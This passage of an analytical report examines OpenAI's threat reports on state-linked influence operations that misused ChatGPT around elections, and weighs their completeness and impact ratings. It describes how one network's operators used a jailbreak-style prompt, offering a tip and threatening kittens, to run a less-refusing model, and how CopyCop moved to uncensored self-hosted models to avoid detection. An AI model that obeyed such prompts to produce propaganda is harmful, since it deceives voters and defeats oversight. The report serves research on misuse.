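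The companies instead produced separate plans. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) compared these in June and described no joint successor to the accord. Microsoft, one of the companies that had announced the accord, did not appear to have updated its election commitments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI heralds cybersecurity, election interference safeguard plans for 2026 midterms* described OpenAI's plan as building on the 2024 commitments, but OpenAI does not mention the accord in the plan. *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that senior lawmakers asked in October for stronger safeguards against foreign influence campaigns as well as deceptive AI content. That request would cover the operations in OpenAI's reports much more clearly than the accord did.

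In April 2025 OpenAI also revised its Preparedness Framework, a December 2023 policy for assessing its most advanced models, so that it no longer tracked the risk of models being used to persuade people. The original version had tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI said it would deal with the risk through its rules for how models behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse, including influence operations.

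The change did not breach the accord, which had expired and had never covered persuasion through text. But it makes the threat reports more important. If OpenAI no longer has to rate a model's persuasive ability under the framework before release, it depends more on catching people who misuse the model afterwards.

OpenAI continued to publish threat reports after the accord ended, including *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* on 21 February 2025. In October 2026 it reported that it had stopped an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets, according to Ahmed's *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026).

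Progress on faked images, the accord's central concern, looks weaker across the industry. The Brennan Center tested six image generators in spring 2026 and again in October, and found real safety improvements at only one company (Ahmed and Doyle 2026, *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*). Ahmed added that most of the chatbots the Center tested could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had created the material themselves. On 20 October OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would use a cartoon style for images that depict election interference or might discourage voting, so that people are less likely to mistake them for photographs.

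## How complete the reports were, and how far their findings can be checked

Without outside audits, the reports are the main evidence of how much misuse OpenAI caught. The October 2024 report is the most helpful of the three because it notes how each of its eleven investigations began.

Seven of the report's eleven cases began with outsiders' work. Tips led OpenAI to the three hacking groups, and reports by Microsoft and Meta led it to Storm-2035 and Stop News. Journalists had already covered the "Russian troll" hoax, and researchers at Clemson University in South Carolina had described the Rwandan network. OpenAI's investigators found the other four: A2Z, Bet Bot, Corrupt Comment and Tort Report. Outsiders were the first to identify two of the report's three election-related networks.

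This shows that people could use OpenAI's models for a political campaign until an outsider noticed, but not how many other campaigns went unnoticed. Estimating that number would take two independent searches and a count of the networks that both found. For example, if outsiders found ten networks that used ChatGPT and OpenAI had already banned eight of them, OpenAI would be catching roughly four in five of the networks that outsiders can see. The October report has no such count. The seven-to-four split can't replace it, because if OpenAI had banned a network before a tip arrived, it would presumably list that network as its own discovery.

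The split may also be unrepresentative. OpenAI calls the eleven cases "a sample" of the activity it disrupted and doesn't explain how it chose them. In the same report, it says it had published over 20 cases since January, and it gives the same figure for operations disrupted. Either OpenAI had left very few cases unpublished, or its count of disrupted operations included only published ones. It describes the number of banned accounts with phrases such as "a cluster" or "a small number" but gives no total, and it doesn't estimate how much activity it missed.

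OpenAI also had only a handful of staff working full-time on threat investigations, far fewer than Meta, according to Zakrzewski's October 2024 profile of Nimmo, *Meet the Russian troll hunter who doesn't trust kettles in US hotels*. But OpenAI says its own AI tools had cut some steps of an investigation from days to minutes.

### The Rwandan network

Rwanda is the best test case, because Clemson and OpenAI both studied the network and published what they found.

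At the end of May 2024, news outlets led by the journalists' network Forbidden Stories published an investigation into the suspicious death of John Williams Ntwali, a Rwandan journalist who had criticised the government. Clemson's Media Forensics Hub then found at least 464 accounts flooding online discussion of the investigation with support for President Paul Kagame's government. One of the researchers put the total at over 650,000 messages in an article on the news site allAfrica. The American broadcaster VOA reported that the hub recognised the use of ChatGPT because some posts on X included parts of the operators' prompts. *Old Despots, New Tricks* (Wack, Linvill and Warren, 2024) described the network in June.

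OpenAI's *Rwandan election content* (2024) describes batches of short comments in English, French and Kinyarwanda that praised the ruling Rwandan Patriotic Front. OpenAI followed up a lead and banned the ChatGPT accounts involved in early July, before the country's elections. Some of the accounts posting the comments did so hundreds of times an hour, and many posted identical text. OpenAI found thousands of these posts, none with more than single-digit replies, likes or shares. Yet at times one of the network's hashtags was among the top ten trends on X in Rwanda.

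OpenAI concluded that open-source research could not determine how much the network contributed to the hashtags' trend rankings. The party's official account, with over 300,000 followers, also used one of the hashtags. Only X could have tested the network's effect, by running its trend rankings again without the network's posts.

Likes and shares are a poor measure of such a campaign. Five thousand posts without a single like can still help a slogan into the trends list, where people who follow none of the accounts may see it. Flooding a discussion can also work without persuading anyone, if it buries what other people are saying. OpenAI took the hashtags into account, so it rated the network "potentially" Category 2 even though it found the network on only one platform. But the rating doesn't distinguish a network that helped make a slogan trend from one that used a slogan already trending.

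The two accounts also differ in scope. OpenAI described the network as focused exclusively on election issues. But Clemson first noticed it defending the government against a journalistic investigation, and VOA quoted a finding that seven of the twenty most cited hashtags attacked Félix Tshisekedi, the president of the neighbouring Democratic Republic of Congo. OpenAI may have been describing only the ChatGPT accounts it banned. That would also help explain why it counted thousands of posts while Clemson counted hundreds of thousands. Even so, OpenAI's report alone would give a reader too narrow an idea of the campaign.

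The ratings also call for caution because Nimmo, who invented the scale, was using it to rate misuse of his employer's product. He wrote the October report with his colleague Michael Flossman. Darren Linvill, one of the Clemson researchers behind the Rwanda study, told Zakrzewski that Nimmo "has certain incentives to downplay the impact".

Linvill's objection is fair, but it concerns incentives. In Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024), he too thought AI posts were unlikely to sway many voters on their own that year. Nimmo had published the scale years before joining OpenAI, and he usually gave the follower counts and reactions behind his ratings, so readers can dispute them individually.

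### What outsiders could check

OpenAI published enough detail for outsiders to check part of its work. The October report lists four web domains that Stop News used and names the Rwandan hashtags. Anyone could look up who registered the domains, read archived copies of the websites, or contact the Welsh school that had announced a partnership with one of them.

For A2Z, OpenAI published screenshots but no list of the roughly 150 accounts it had sampled. It did the same for the other three operations it found by itself. The public can therefore check the findings more easily when someone else had already exposed the operation than when OpenAI is the only source. Other companies received more information in private.

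Outsiders cannot check some of the claims, such as whether a given comment came from OpenAI's models, because only OpenAI can see the prompts. In a few cases, OpenAI itself could see little of what happened next. For example, Bet Bot apparently sent its gambling links in private messages, and OpenAI acknowledged that its evidence there was partial.

Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Renée DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory raised this problem after the first report. In their op-ed, *Propagandists are using AI too* (CSET, 2024), they approved of OpenAI's attention to impact, since exaggerating the threat can itself damage trust in elections. But they noted that the report offered only summaries and selected examples, and they wanted OpenAI to share data with independent researchers. Twitter had already regularly released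 sets of posts from state-linked accounts, and Meta had given outside researchers access to material from networks it removed. With similar data from OpenAI, someone other than Nimmo could have rated the operations.

### Operations that outsiders found

Another way to test the reports is to check whether OpenAI covered the networks that outsiders linked to its models in 2024.

OpenAI's reports omit the largest operation aimed at American voters. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) documented at least 686 accounts on X that had posted over 130,000 times since January 2024. The accounts posed as conservatives and only replied to other people's posts. They supported Trump, attacked four Democratic candidates for the Senate and backed the losing candidates in two Republican primaries. Like Bet Bot, they also chatted about sport, probably as camouflage.

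On 7 May one of the network's accounts told Senator Sherrod Brown that it was "an AI language model trained by OpenAI". In June the network switched to Dolphin, a model tuned to refuse fewer requests. Its operators had apparently copied a prompt in which Dolphin's creator promises the model a $2,000 tip for obeying and warns that a kitten will die each time it refuses. Fragments of this prompt appeared in the posts.

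By mid-September the network's posts had received 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, or about one reaction for every 23 posts. By this measure, it did as badly as any operation in OpenAI's reports. But a typical post got several dozen views. At 30 views each, 130,000 posts would have nearly four million views, though many could be repeat views by the same people. Linvill and Warren compared the posts to yard signs, which may make passers-by think a candidate has a lot of support even if they don't react to the signs.

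OpenAI named all four networks with election content that it had disrupted by October, and this network isn't among them. OpenAI may have missed it, or blocked its accounts automatically without tracing what they belonged to. The omission is less serious than the network's total output suggests, because output rose sharply only in mid-June, around the time the network switched to Dolphin. A chatbot's output about who made it is also weak evidence, since other developers' models trained on ChatGPT's output sometimes identify themselves as OpenAI's.

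The evidence is better for DCWeekly, a Russian-backed website that posed as an American news outlet. On 20 September 2023 it began using AI to rewrite other outlets' articles, and one article from that day carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. For *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues collected 22,889 of the site's articles from April to November 2023 and compared those from before and after the change. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, even compared with the site's busier months, and the articles covered a wider range of topics. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the older ones. The researchers could not rule out other changes at the site at the same time.

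DCWeekly also helped to spread a false story that President Zelensky of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts, which tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated on social media. The rewritten articles mostly served to make the site look like a real newspaper. This is a serious problem for the argument that low engagement limits how much AI could have contributed, because an AI-written article that nobody shares can still make the invented story beside it more believable.

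None of OpenAI's three reports covers DCWeekly or the wider group of websites, which the security company Recorded Future (2024) tracked as CopyCop. The Next Web (2024) reported that Recorded Future's analysts believed the network used OpenAI's technology. Over three days in May 2024, the network registered 120 new websites aimed at the US elections. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) found that by early June the sites' AI-generated content had received little to no amplification on social media, which matches OpenAI's findings about other operations.

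Two more networks came to light after the October report:

- On US election day, DW's *AI-driven bot network trying to help Trump win US election* (2024) described at least several dozen pro-Trump accounts that the researcher Elise Thomas had found on X. Some had announced that OpenAI made them. Thomas passed them to OpenAI and saw little sign of authentic engagement.
- Dimitriadis (2024), in *Ghana Becomes the Latest Nation Targeted With AI-generated Election Misinformation*, reported 171 fake accounts using ChatGPT to promote Ghana's ruling party before the December election. OpenAI's February 2025 threat report covered an effort to influence that election, according to Axios.

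Outsiders mostly found operators who had carelessly posted a prompt or a model's refusal, and they would have missed careful ones. OpenAI doesn't depend on such mistakes to find operators, but it can't track those who switch to another company's model.

Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* reported in September 2025 that the CopyCop network had moved to running uncensored models on its own servers. It had probably adapted them from Meta's Llama 3, whose weights anyone can download. AI companies can't see who uses such models or ban them. TechLetters' *AI propaganda factories* argues that all serious operators will do the same, because commercial services can detect them and shut them down, and that threat reports will therefore miss the most important activity.

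That prediction goes too far for now, because some professionals evidently still pay for chatbot subscriptions. All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) published details from Artur Tevosyan's invoices for both chatbots. Tevosyan worked on influence campaigns in the Central African Republic for an organisation that Russia's foreign intelligence service controls.

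### Whether the bans lasted

OpenAI's bans interrupted operations more often than they ended them. The Rwandan operators opened new ChatGPT accounts, which OpenAI also banned, and some A2Z accounts were posting again within three months.

Storm-2035 also came back, and OpenAI banned its operators again. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025), from that June's threat report, describes operators who wrote prompts in Persian and asked for about a dozen tweets at a time in English or Spanish. Their accounts on X posed as residents of the United States, Britain, Ireland and Venezuela and posted about Latino rights, Scottish independence, Irish reunification and Iran's military strength. One account that usually wrote in English about Scotland switched to Spanish to post about Gaza, perhaps by mistake.

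Typical tweets got 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments. OpenAI rated the revived operation Category 1, down from a low Category 2 in 2024, partly because it found the operators' comments on only one platform, X, this time. OpenAI also thought the operators were making more effort to keep different lines of work separate. If they ran other parts of the operation without ChatGPT, OpenAI would have been less likely to see those parts.

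### The later reports

OpenAI disrupted and reported over 40 networks between its first threat report in February 2024 and October 2025. This figure excludes any networks it disrupted without reporting, so the total is unknown. The reports also cover more than public posts. In June 2025, GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) described Chinese propagandists who had ChatGPT write performance reviews of their work for their bosses.

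OpenAI still relied on outside leads. Its February 2026 report included "No Bell", a Russian operation in Africa that OpenAI investigated after Meta shared information, according to ADF Magazine. Code for Africa, a data journalism organisation, verified the campaign separately. The Nigerian newspaper Vanguard reported that some of the campaign's articles, by a supposed expert, reached Microsoft's news portal MSN. Unlike most of the 2024 operations, this one reached readers through a real outlet.

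OpenAI was more open about its methods in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) than in its 2024 reports. The 2026 report covers the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community whose website ranked countries by "sovereignty" in ways that flattered Russia. OpenAI checked a sample of 36 articles on the site and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. It named the institute, linked to the original articles and admitted that it could not explain the role of several real people in Israel who seemed to represent the institute. OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of Category 3. The campaign's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, but its social media posts got few views.

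Outsiders could check much of this. The institute's website listed at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations. Jessica Brandt, who works at the council and is a former head of the US government's centre on foreign influence, reported in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that none of them had heard of the institute. UNICEF denied being a partner. The institute disputed press coverage of the findings but did not address UNICEF's denial. Meta used OpenAI's information to disrupt related activity on Facebook and Instagram. Brandt wants all AI companies to publish such reports routinely, as social media companies do, because AI companies can see activity that governments and platforms may not.

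OpenAI's ratings were low until its October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*. The report covered the Iranian operation with the invented journalists and a Russian one, "Dark Clark", that used a fake persona to run a research centre in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. The centre's local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

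NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reported that stories placed in established news outlets appeared to have reached more people than fake social media accounts did. Some of the evidence comes from reports the operators wrote for their superiors, which claimed, among other things, that a member of the European Parliament had responded. The operators had reason to exaggerate to their superiors, although OpenAI looked into the claims. The operators of "Dark Clark" used ChatGPT mainly for these internal reports, so its high rating measures how far the operation spread and is little evidence of what AI added.

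The finding of low impact has held up for what OpenAI mostly saw in 2024, which was fake accounts posting comments that few people noticed, but not for operations that get their stories into real news outlets. The October report came out less than four weeks before the US midterm elections, but its summary describes "geopolitical messaging" and does not mention the midterms, so readers can learn little from it about what voters saw in that campaign.
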